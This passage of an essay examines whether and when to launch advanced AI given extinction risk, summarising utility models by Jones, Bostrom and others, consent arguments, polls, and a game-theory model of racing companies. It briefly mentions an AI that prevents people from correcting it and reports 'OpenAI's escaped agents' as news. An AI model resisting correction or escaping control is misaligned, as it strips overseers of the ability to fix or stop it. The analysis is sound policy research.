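With a curvature of 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, a rise of only 57%. Society runs the AI for 4.5 years and has a 96% chance of survival. With a curvature of 3, society stops the AI after 2.4 years.

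At a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/*d* is 5, which is below today's *v*, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of its utility function. A lower yearly risk can raise the total risk, because society may run the AI for longer. If *d* were 0.5%, a society with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 140 years, and its total chance of extinction would rise from 33% to 50%.

### Why the curve matters so much

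Well-being has no upper limit with logarithmic utility, but it does with a curvature of 2. In the latter case, if a year of life today has a utility of 6, doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and no increase can raise it above 7.

The table applies Jones's curves to a simpler gamble, in which people either die or immediately and permanently become richer. It gives the break-even risk for each gain.

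| Rise in consumption | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55-fold | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 8% |

All three utility curves fit the same figure for what Americans will pay for safety today, and they give roughly similar results for a doubling of consumption. They diverge at levels of wealth that almost nobody has experienced. Most estimates of the curvature of individuals' utility are above 1, which favors caution, but those estimates come from people with ordinary incomes.

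The upper limit also affects Bostrom's assumption that life after a launch might be twice as good. With a curvature of 2, wealth alone could never make life more than 17% better. Consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to make life twice as good under logarithmic utility. Someone who thinks extra money loses its value quickly therefore needs another reason to expect life to become twice as good, such as better health or new kinds of experience.

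AI might raise the limit on how much wellbeing wealth can provide. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden (2024) relays Philip Trammell's argument that people with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought today's medicines or electronics. If new products doubled the limit from 7 to 14, the break-even extinction risk for unlimited wealth would rise from 14% to 57%.

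The curves also give implausible results for people with low incomes. With a curvature of 2, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that the billions of people who live on less would be better off dead. Because the curve is so wrong about them, it is a poor guide to life at 55 times average consumption.

### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

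Jones's second model is closer to the launch decision. People either adopt AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so people live 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a *singularity*. AI might also halve the death rate, raising the average life to 200 years. The discount rate is 1%. The table shows the break-even risks.

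| Curvature | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If curvature is 1 or lower, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and therefore prefers a higher curvature. With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. That is about half the 14% in the earlier table, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit on utility anyway.

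Halving the death rate raises the break-even risk of extinction far more than infinite wealth does. At a 1% discount rate and a 1% death rate, the rest of a person's life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. At a 0.5% death rate, it is worth 67. People could therefore accept a 25% risk of extinction for the extra years alone. Wealth adds less because life is already nearly as good as money can make it, while medicine adds more years of life, which are what extinction would take away.

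On Jones's assumptions, extending life to 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, would by itself justify an extinction risk of about 46%. The two models start from different benefits, but in both, large risks are acceptable mainly because people would live longer. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no major medical advances should accept a risk of only a few percent, unless their utility is close to logarithmic.

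In Jones's model, the effect of giving the future more weight depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. With a singularity and a curvature of 2, discounting the future much less lowers the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, so a planner who counts everyone equally would accept a 50% risk.

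Jones's planner assumes that nobody will ever live to 200 unless she launches now, which is why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that concern for future people favors caution. If ordinary medicine or a later launch would let people live that long within a century, most future generations would have long lives anyway, and she would have little reason to risk their existence.

The result also depends on how much the planner values a larger population. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if the planner values people in proportion to their number, but 8% if the value of each additional person falls quickly, as the value of extra money does. A commenter on *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth*, an online discussion of Jones's paper, objects that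 Jones leaves out digital people. They could use new wealth to make copies of themselves, so extra wealth might not lose value as Jones assumes.

### Growth without AI, and time for safety work

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden lets it continue to grow by 2% a year and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With 10% growth under AI, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from 31% to 14%. The optimal time is shorter because AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and because extinction would also destroy the growth that people could have had without AI.

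Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with growth of 30% a year once the AI runs. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, with losses of up to about 0.4% of the value of the future. It helps when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case it adds 3.27%. A planner with high curvature would run the AI for only a few years, so she gains little from reducing its yearly risk.

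His results for longer pauses are less reliable. In August 2025, he reported that a coding error had affected them and that the corrected code showed worthwhile pauses where the original had shown none.

Delay looks much better in Jones's second model, where nobody can limit the danger by switching the AI off after a few years. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further, but he doesn't calculate a launch date. The next table adds waiting to his model, assuming the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year while ordinary growth continues.

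| What a successful launch brings | Curvature | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1 | 12 years | 6% |
| 10% growth | 2 | 30 years | 0.8% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 2 | 13 years | 5% |

The person in the second row waits longest because she gains little from being rich sooner. Even after 30 years, launching is only about 1% better for her than never launching. In the third row, the prospect of a longer life gives her a reason to hurry, but she would still wait more than a decade.

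### What a planner would pay to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that very fast growth would require people to hand over the most important decisions to AI, because human deliberation would slow the economy. They conclude that society can't have the full benefits of AI while keeping control. The planner in their model chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and much faster growth under AI, with some chance that the AI's goals conflict with human survival.

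In the main case, curvature is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year. The planner accepts a chance of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. She would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At her discount rate, everything after that date is worth about 0.28% of the whole future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. If the danger keeps growing as people get richer, she rejects the AI altogether.

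The acceptable risk of 0.28% is much lower than any in Jones's tables, mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life. They set utility at zero for someone at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. Under their utility function, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for Jones's average American. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption. If their model used his value and kept everything else the same, the acceptable risk would be 16%.

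Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay if nobody could stop AI but money could make it safe. Here they use logarithmic utility, under which a year of life is worth a more plausible 11 years of consumption. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Consumption would at first fall to an eighth of today's level, but at 30% growth it would recover in about seven years.

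The same assumptions imply that the planner would wait up to eight years if that eliminated the 10% risk, with people living normally in the meantime. She would also give up 25% of consumption every year to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after fifty years.

### Spending to make the launch safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones takes the launch date as given. In the model, the danger comes once, at the end of a decade, and society decides how much to spend beforehand to reduce it.

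Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid infection. If AI carries a risk at least as large, spending a similar share of GDP on safety might be reasonable. Jones doesn't rely on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. People also understood how staying at home would reduce infections much better than anyone understands how to make superintelligence safe.

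His main argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. How much society should spend also depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of GDP it spends on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 180, which is $10 million divided by a year's consumption of $56,000. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

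Jones's full baseline assumes that spending is much more effective and can remove up to half of the risk. Society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending can remove only up to a fifth of the risk, society should spend 5.9% a year. These figures count only people now alive. Also counting a future generation as large as today's population raises the recommended spending in the baseline to 29.5%.

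Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them, society should spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. For example, the best amount would be zero if the starting risk in the baseline were 0.1% instead of 1%. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. That figure is old, but 8.1% of American GDP would be more than $2 trillion a year.

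When the risk is small, spending money to reduce it is better for people alive today than waiting. In Jones's baseline, spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. A year's delay could not be worthwhile for a reduction that small, because about 0.8% of the world's population would die during that year.

When the risk is large, people may want both to delay the launch and to fund safety research. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with the actual death rate and a 20% initial risk, the best wait is about eleven years if the risk falls by 10% a year. If extra money doubled that pace, the best wait would be eight years, and the risk at launch would be 3% instead of 6%. People who want the benefits of AI soon therefore have a good reason to pay for safety research. How much extra money would help is uncertain, because nobody has measured its effect on the pace of safety work, and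 some of that work may have to wait for more advanced systems.

### When people can't switch the danger off

In Jones's first model, people can get rid of the danger from AI and keep the wealth it has brought. It is hard to see how they could do this in practice, because the economy would depend on the AI and people would still know how to build it.

Suppose instead that the 1% yearly risk continued for as long as humanity lasted. With the death rate, discount rate and ordinary growth of Jones's second model, even a planner with logarithmic utility would refuse 10% growth. With the same growth rate and yearly risk in the first model, she accepted a one in three chance of extinction. She refuses here because she can no longer stop taking the risk, and because ordinary growth gives her a better alternative.

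Growiec and Prettner also consider the lasting danger that an AI might begin with good goals but prevent people from correcting it when circumstances change or mistakes are found. In their main case, the planner accepts at most a 1.2% chance that such an AI causes extinction after fifty years.

All these models also have a single planner, though real people would want different things. With a curvature of 2, an American who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of her own consumption and would never switch on Jones's first AI. One who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would run the AI for more than eleven years, at a total risk of 11%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that poorer countries might tolerate more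 risk for this reason, and that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, so a planner with average preferences may be a poor guide to what will happen.

The value of a statistical life is also least reliable for large risks like the ones considered here. It is estimated from small risks, such as a one in 10,000 chance of death, which a person might pay $1,000 to avoid. At the same rate, avoiding a 20% chance of death would be worth $2 million to her, far more than most people could pay. As the risk grows, her budget limits how much she would pay to avoid it, but not how much she might demand to accept it.

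Those small dangers also threaten one person at a time. Like Bostrom, Jones counts only each person's own chance of dying, and he acknowledges that treating extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risks. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects her children to survive her if she dies, and her wages don't show how much more pay she would want if the same accident would also kill them.

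## Consent, fairness and who bears the risk

A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to the danger, and so has the heart patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy. A surgeon who operated on her against her will would wrong her even if the operation raised her life expectancy, because the decision is hers. Launching advanced AI would expose eight billion people to the risk, and the few who could launch it have asked almost none of the others for consent. A favorable expected value may therefore not be enough to justify a launch.

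### Asking the passengers

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who sees a canal bridge starting to lift and asks the family in his car whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5, and names three differences: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI risk, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk. He thinks all three oblige Altman to be more cautious than the driver.

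The stakes with advanced AI are larger on both sides, though. Bostrom's picture is closer to a case where one passenger is having a heart attack and the taxi is taking her to a hospital, so five minutes might save her. The family could then reasonably disagree about the jump, but the driver should still ask them first.

Any patient can refuse a medical treatment, but it is harder to say what consent would mean for eight billion people. If everyone could veto a launch, a single refusal would stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects. If a majority could overrule the rest, some people would face the danger without having agreed to it or being able to opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical standard doesn't fit and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters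 understood it. He would want this even if extinction were impossible, because a successful launch would still transform everyone's work and society.

In his 2026 essay, Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. An American election could not meet this standard, since Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. He also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, which he thinks suggests an elitist attitude.

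Voting on an acceptable risk would also give a different answer from averaging the risks people would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development, and puts his own at 2%. If a third of people would accept a 50% risk, a third 10%, and a third 1%, the average would be about 20%, but a majority would approve a launch only if the risk were 10% or less. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Voters would therefore have to agree to a total risk.

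### Those who die during the wait

Delay is also imposed without consent, since nobody has asked the 170,000 people who die each day whether they would rather wait for a safer launch. The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls extinction "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He argues that people already endanger others without permission when they drive to work or pass on the flu. He also believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, but he offers no evidence.

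Häggström agrees that tiny risks need no permission, so the disagreement is partly about the size of the risk. Road crashes kill about one person in 7,000 each year, and a 20% launch risk is more than a thousand times as large. Drivers also mostly face the same danger they impose, under traffic laws that voters can change. Decker replies that anyone who argues about the numbers has already accepted that only consequences matter. That doesn't follow, because a town can let people light barbecues without asking the neighbors and still forbid them to store explosives.

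His point that delay also lacks unanimous consent is harder to answer. Suppose a surgeon can operate on all the patients in a ward or on none, and some want the operation while others refuse it. Either choice overrides somebody's wishes. The lack of unanimous consent therefore can't settle whether to launch advanced AI or wait.

Two differences still favor waiting. The surgeon would cause any deaths from the operation, whereas the disease causes the deaths if he waits, and many people think killing is worse than failing to save. Waiting also lets the patients who survive change their minds later. But if nearly everyone in the ward wanted the operation, these differences would hardly entitle a few patients to deny it to the rest. Häggström's argument is therefore a reason to ask people, but it doesn't settle what they should answer. His condition would be met if a solid majority of the world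 knowingly voted to launch at a 10% risk.

### Two deals with the same score

A reader of the online version of Bostrom's paper objected that its models score a 20% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a fifth of the population. Almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer that plan to the gamble, because it guarantees survivors who could have children. The gamble must therefore be at least as bad as the plan.

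The objection applies to the timing models as well as to the 97% break-even risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the simplest timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. The model gives that risk the same score as killing 2.6 billion people.

The table compares the two deals at 20% and adds a third, in which someone chooses the victims. Average remaining life is 1,120 years in all three.

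| Deal | Each person's chance of dying | Average number of deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance that everyone dies | 20% | 1.6 billion | Everyone or no one |
| A random fifth of people die | 20% | 1.6 billion | 6.4 billion |
| A chosen fifth of people die | 100% for some, zero for others | 1.6 billion | 6.4 billion |

How fair each option is depends on whether one judges it before or after the outcome. Beforehand, the gamble and the random killing are equally fair, because everyone runs the same risk. Killing chosen victims is less fair, because they have no chance of surviving. Afterward, only the gamble has treated everyone alike, since the random killing leaves 1.6 billion people dead and gives the other 6.4 billion very long lives.

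Bostrom replied that a lottery would equalize people's chances, but that some egalitarians also care about unequal outcomes. He added that there may be reasons to regard killing a random group of people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same.

Neither answer fully meets the objection. Equality is a poor reason to prefer the gamble if the equal outcome may be everyone's death. The difference between killing people and allowing progress could excuse a government that declines to stop AI companies, but it does much less to excuse a company that launches the system itself.

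The objection has a weakness too. Suppose eight billion people each freely chose an operation with a 20% death rate. Almost exactly 1.6 billion of them would die, as in the random killing, but nobody would call it a massacre. So the number of deaths can't be the only thing that makes the killing horrible. Much of the horror comes from the victims' lack of consent, and consent is equally absent from the gamble if nobody asks. The thought experiment doesn't show that every gamble of this size is wrong, but it does show that a model which counts only expected years of life would rate the killing and the voluntary operations the same.

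### Who gains from an early launch

The timing models assume that everyone has 40 years left to live. Bostrom points out that real people differ, and that those who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. The table applies his simplest timing formula to three people, assuming the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Years left without a launch | Risk at launch after a worthwhile wait | Best wait if risk today is 20% | Best wait if risk today is 50% |
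|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 70 | 11% | 5.4 years | 14 years |

The conflict between young and old is sharper than the formula suggests, because the formula gives each person a constant death rate. A healthy twenty-year-old woman in a rich country already has the death rate that a launch would give her in Bostrom's models, so a launch would not protect her until she started to age. If launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, she does best to wait about 25 years, when her chance of dying has risen to a little over 0.2% a year, but an eighty-five-year-old would almost certainly die during that wait.

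People whose lives are bad also have less to lose. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone a quality of life of 1 and people discount at 3%. The break-even risk is then 55% for someone whose life now rates 0.8 and 78% for someone whose life rates 0.4. But this assumes that poor people would get the benefits. If the second person had less than about a 36% chance of getting them, and otherwise lived as before, her break-even risk would be lower than the first person's. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he sets that question aside.

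He considers *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. On this view, the interests of the old, sick and poor get extra weight, so the best launch date comes sooner. Suppose half of all people have 10 years left and half have 70, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. A planner who counts both groups equally waits about four and a half years, but if she counts the years of the group with 10 left double, she waits two and a half.

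Bostrom argues that poor people tend to have fewer years left to live than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. Their youth narrows the gap but doesn't close it, so they still tend to have less time to wait for advanced AI.

The young can object that they are worse off than the old because they have lived fewer years. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old will both die at thirty unless they get a therapy that would let them live to fifty, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less. Bostrom finds total lifespan a more plausible measure. In rich countries, he suggests, the people with the shortest total lifespans may be those now around eighty, since children can expect decades of medical progress. This measure would again favor an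 early launch.

But this measures how long people would live if nobody launched. A failed launch would kill the ten-year-old at ten and the eighty-year-old at eighty. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to whoever actually ends up with the shortest life would consider that outcome especially bad, which is a reason to wait. Children would also die during a delay, roughly six million a year. Each percentage point of extinction risk adds about 20 million expected child deaths.

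Bostrom thinks the concern that grandparents and grandchildren have for each other roughly cancels out if everyone counts equally. But giving the old extra weight also gives extra weight to the grandchildren they care about, which moves the best launch date slightly later.

### What people say they want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, released a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). The signatories include five Nobel laureates and, according to Fortune (2025), Mike Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Like Häggström, the signatories treat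 public agreement as a separate condition from safety. But the statement doesn't specify how much agreement is enough, or whether "public" means Americans or everyone.

At the same time, the institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, which Bryson Gillette conducted online and describes in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read that superhuman AI would significantly outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% wanted it developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

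Press accounts blurred the differences between these answers. Fortune reported that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it is provably safe, although nearly half of that group had chosen "never". In the Future of Life Institute's press release, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it also includes about 11% who were content with normal business development.

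In the survey, 58% of respondents called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one. Sixty-six percent called possible extinction a good reason not to build it. Respondents could give both answers, so the results don't measure how they would weigh these benefits against the risk of extinction.

Several pollsters asked about slowing down AI in September 2026, when OpenAI's escaped agents and Coxon's resignation were in the news. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* report two American surveys. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a third, about a bill in Congress. Irtafax's Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) covers a poll that Politico commissioned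 in six countries.

| Pollster | Who answered | What they judged | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults | Slowing AI development | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
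| Public First | Over 2,000 people each in the US, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain | Pausing or continuing work on more powerful AI | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue | Irtafax |

A survey of 2,051 American adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because respondents hoped for medical breakthroughs and wanted to stay ahead of China. This can be consistent with the support for a permanent ban on superintelligence, since someone can want better medical software without wanting superhuman AI. People's answers about "AI" in general are therefore weak evidence of whether they would support launching a superhuman system.

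The polls don't show that older people are eager for advanced AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions tended to be older and supporters tended to be younger, the reverse of what Bostrom's models imply is best for them. In the AP-NORC poll, younger people were more worried about the speed of AI development, at 70% of those under 30 compared with 60% of those 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age. Bostrom allows for such results, because people may care about their grandchildren or future generations, disagree about the risk, or misunderstand their own interests.

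The polls are good evidence that AI companies don't have majority consent to launch superintelligence as soon as they can. In the six-country poll, at most 40% of people in any country favored even continuing toward more powerful systems. But support for a pause barely reached half, so a pause would also lack the solid majority that Häggström demands for a launch. The six countries contain only about 8% of the world's population, and people in poorer countries might answer differently.

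It is unclear whether better-informed people would be more cautious. Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the test covered AI's ability to deceive people, so high scorers may have heard more warnings. Of the people who knew the technology from working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development.

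A poll question would come closer to informed consent if it included the harm of waiting as well as the risk of launching. A pollster could say that a launch today has a 90% chance of ending disease and a 10% chance of killing everyone, that five years of work would halve the risk, and that about 310 million people would die in the meantime. Respondents could then choose to launch now, wait five years or never launch. Their answers would test Decker's claim that people would take the deal, which the results above cannot do. But respondents would still be judging invented probabilities, because there is no record of past launches like the record of past operations that a surgeon can share with a patient.

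## Delay when rivals may continue and bans may outlast their purpose

In the timing models, one decision-maker controls the launch date, but in practice nobody has that control. A company can postpone its own launch but not its rivals', and a government can stop only the work it can find and reach, so an attempt by either to delay advanced AI may fail.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of catastrophe and five years of safety work would halve it to 10%. If a successful launch is worth 100 to people alive today, launching now is worth 80. Life without the technology is worth 30, as in the opening bet. About 4% of people would die during the five years, so a delay that works is worth 0.96 × 90, or about 86.

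The delay could also go wrong in three ways. A developer might continue in secret and launch after two years, with a 25% risk of catastrophe. The work might move to countries with laxer rules, where someone launches after five years with a 40% risk. Or the ban might never end. The table uses invented probabilities for a well-enforced delay and a badly enforced one.

| What happens | Value | Chance if well enforced | Chance if badly enforced |
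|---|---|---|---|
| The delay works | 86 | 80% | 50% |
| A developer launches in secret | 74 | 10% | 20% |
| Less careful developers launch | 58 | 5% | 20% |
| The ban never ends | 30 | 5% | 10% |
| Expected value | | 81 | 72 |

The well-enforced delay is slightly better than launching today. The badly enforced delay is clearly worse, even though it works half the time, because a successful delay gains only six points, while a launch by less careful developers loses 22 and a permanent ban loses 50.

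But the figure of 80 is for a launch today by a careful developer. If the alternative to delay is a race in which everyone neglects safety to be first, the risk might be 35%, and not delaying would be worth only 65. Even the badly enforced delay would then be better, as it would be at any race risk above about 28%. Judging a pause therefore requires estimating both how dangerous the race would be and how well the pause would work.

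### Two companies that would both rather stop

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would probably advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also preferred this, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why companies that want the same thing might fail to get it.

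In a simple example, two companies each have a business worth 100. If one continues developing AI while the other stops, the first company's business grows to 120 and the other's shrinks to 80. If both continue, neither gains on the other. A catastrophe would destroy both businesses, and it is just as likely if one company continues as if both do. The table shows the expected value of each choice to a company.

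| Company's choice | 10% risk, rival stops | 10% risk, rival continues | 30% risk, rival stops | 30% risk, rival continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | 72 | 100 | 56 |
| Continue | 108 | 90 | 84 | 70 |

At a 10% risk, each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both stopped. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. At a 30% risk, each company does better by doing the same as its rival, so stopping is in its own interest if it is confident that the other will stop.

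People often defend AI development by saying that if we don't build it, someone else will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this defense and invites readers to enter their own probability of doom. In the example, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a risk of about 17%, so two companies with identical businesses could disagree about whether a promise to stop is worth keeping if they estimate the risk differently.

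### How far the race goes

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies improve their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster at any moment depends only on the more advanced company's technology and drops to zero once both companies have stopped. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever.

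A company gains from going further as long as the percentage rate at which progress raises its profits exceeds the hazard rate. The value of progress depends on the rival's position, which sets limits on how far the race goes. The lower limit is where a company would stop if its rival had never started, and the upper limit is where it would stop if its rival were level with it but about to stop. Companies in a close race keep going as if the rival were about to stop, even though its progress keeps cancelling their gains.

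If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the upper limit, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone.

One of the examples has a simple formula for the upper limit:

*T* = (1/κ) ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]

Here β is how fast better technology enlarges the market, γ is how strongly a technological lead increases a company's share of it, λ₀ is the hazard rate at the start, and κ is how fast that rate rises. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. If a lead doesn't affect market share (γ = 0), both companies stop after 1.0 units of time, when the cumulative chance of disaster is 22%. If γ is 1, the lower limit is 1.9, with a 44% chance of disaster, and the upper limit is 3.5, with a 78% chance. With rivalry this moderate, the companies continue to the upper limit in the equilibrium that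 Fudenberg and Koh work out.

So even companies that trust and observe each other perfectly may stop very late. They stop when the danger to their profits outweighs the gain from more progress, without counting the danger to everyone else's lives.

### Slow news and low trust

A company that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out that it has stopped, and the danger continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rate is constant at 1. If one unit of time is a year and neither company ever stopped, disaster would come after a year on average. Each company's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%, and both discount the future at 10%. Each would stop immediately if it were sure the other would too.

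Racing until disaster is nevertheless an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own plan, if news of a stop takes longer on average than

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α) = (1 − 0.5 + 0.25)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years

In this formula, λ is the hazard rate, α and β are the effects of a company's progress on its own and its rival's profits, and *r* is the discount rate. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each company, compared with 1.2 years for racing, so even a small chance that the rival finds out in time makes stopping first worthwhile. Slow detection alone would therefore rarely keep a race this dangerous going. When detection is fast, each company may still hold out briefly, hoping the other stops first, but the overshoot shrinks as detection gets faster.

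Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each company thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. The results below are for the same example, with an average detection time of two years.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | They may stop at once, and an endless race between two willing companies becomes less likely as trust rises |

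Trust lets companies coordinate if they are willing to stop, but it does not restrain a company that is unwilling. If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing, the probability that two willing companies race forever is at most about 4%. But there is a 75% chance that at least one company will never stop, and one is enough to cause the disaster.

The thresholds are low because the example assumes a high hazard rate. With a rate of 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each company thinks there is at least a 38% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh call the type that never stops "crazy", but a sensible company that believed the hazard rate was below 0.5 would behave the same way in this example. AI researchers' risk estimates vary widely, so companies have reason to worry about such a rival.

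Faster detection can make cooperation harder. At a trust level of about 8%, the companies can stop together if news of whether the other has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each company prefers to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the arrangement fails. Cooperation becomes possible again below about seven months, because stopping first is then worthwhile.

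These results also depend on the danger ending when the companies stop. If the danger continues at the level they have reached, as it might if powerful systems remain in use, stopping prevents only further increases. A severe but constant hazard would then give them no reason to stop, and companies already facing a high risk would have less to lose by adding to it. Stopping is also permanent in the model, but real companies can resume development. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to resume could help enforce an early stop, but could also sustain a race past the upper limit.

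### Cutting corners on safety

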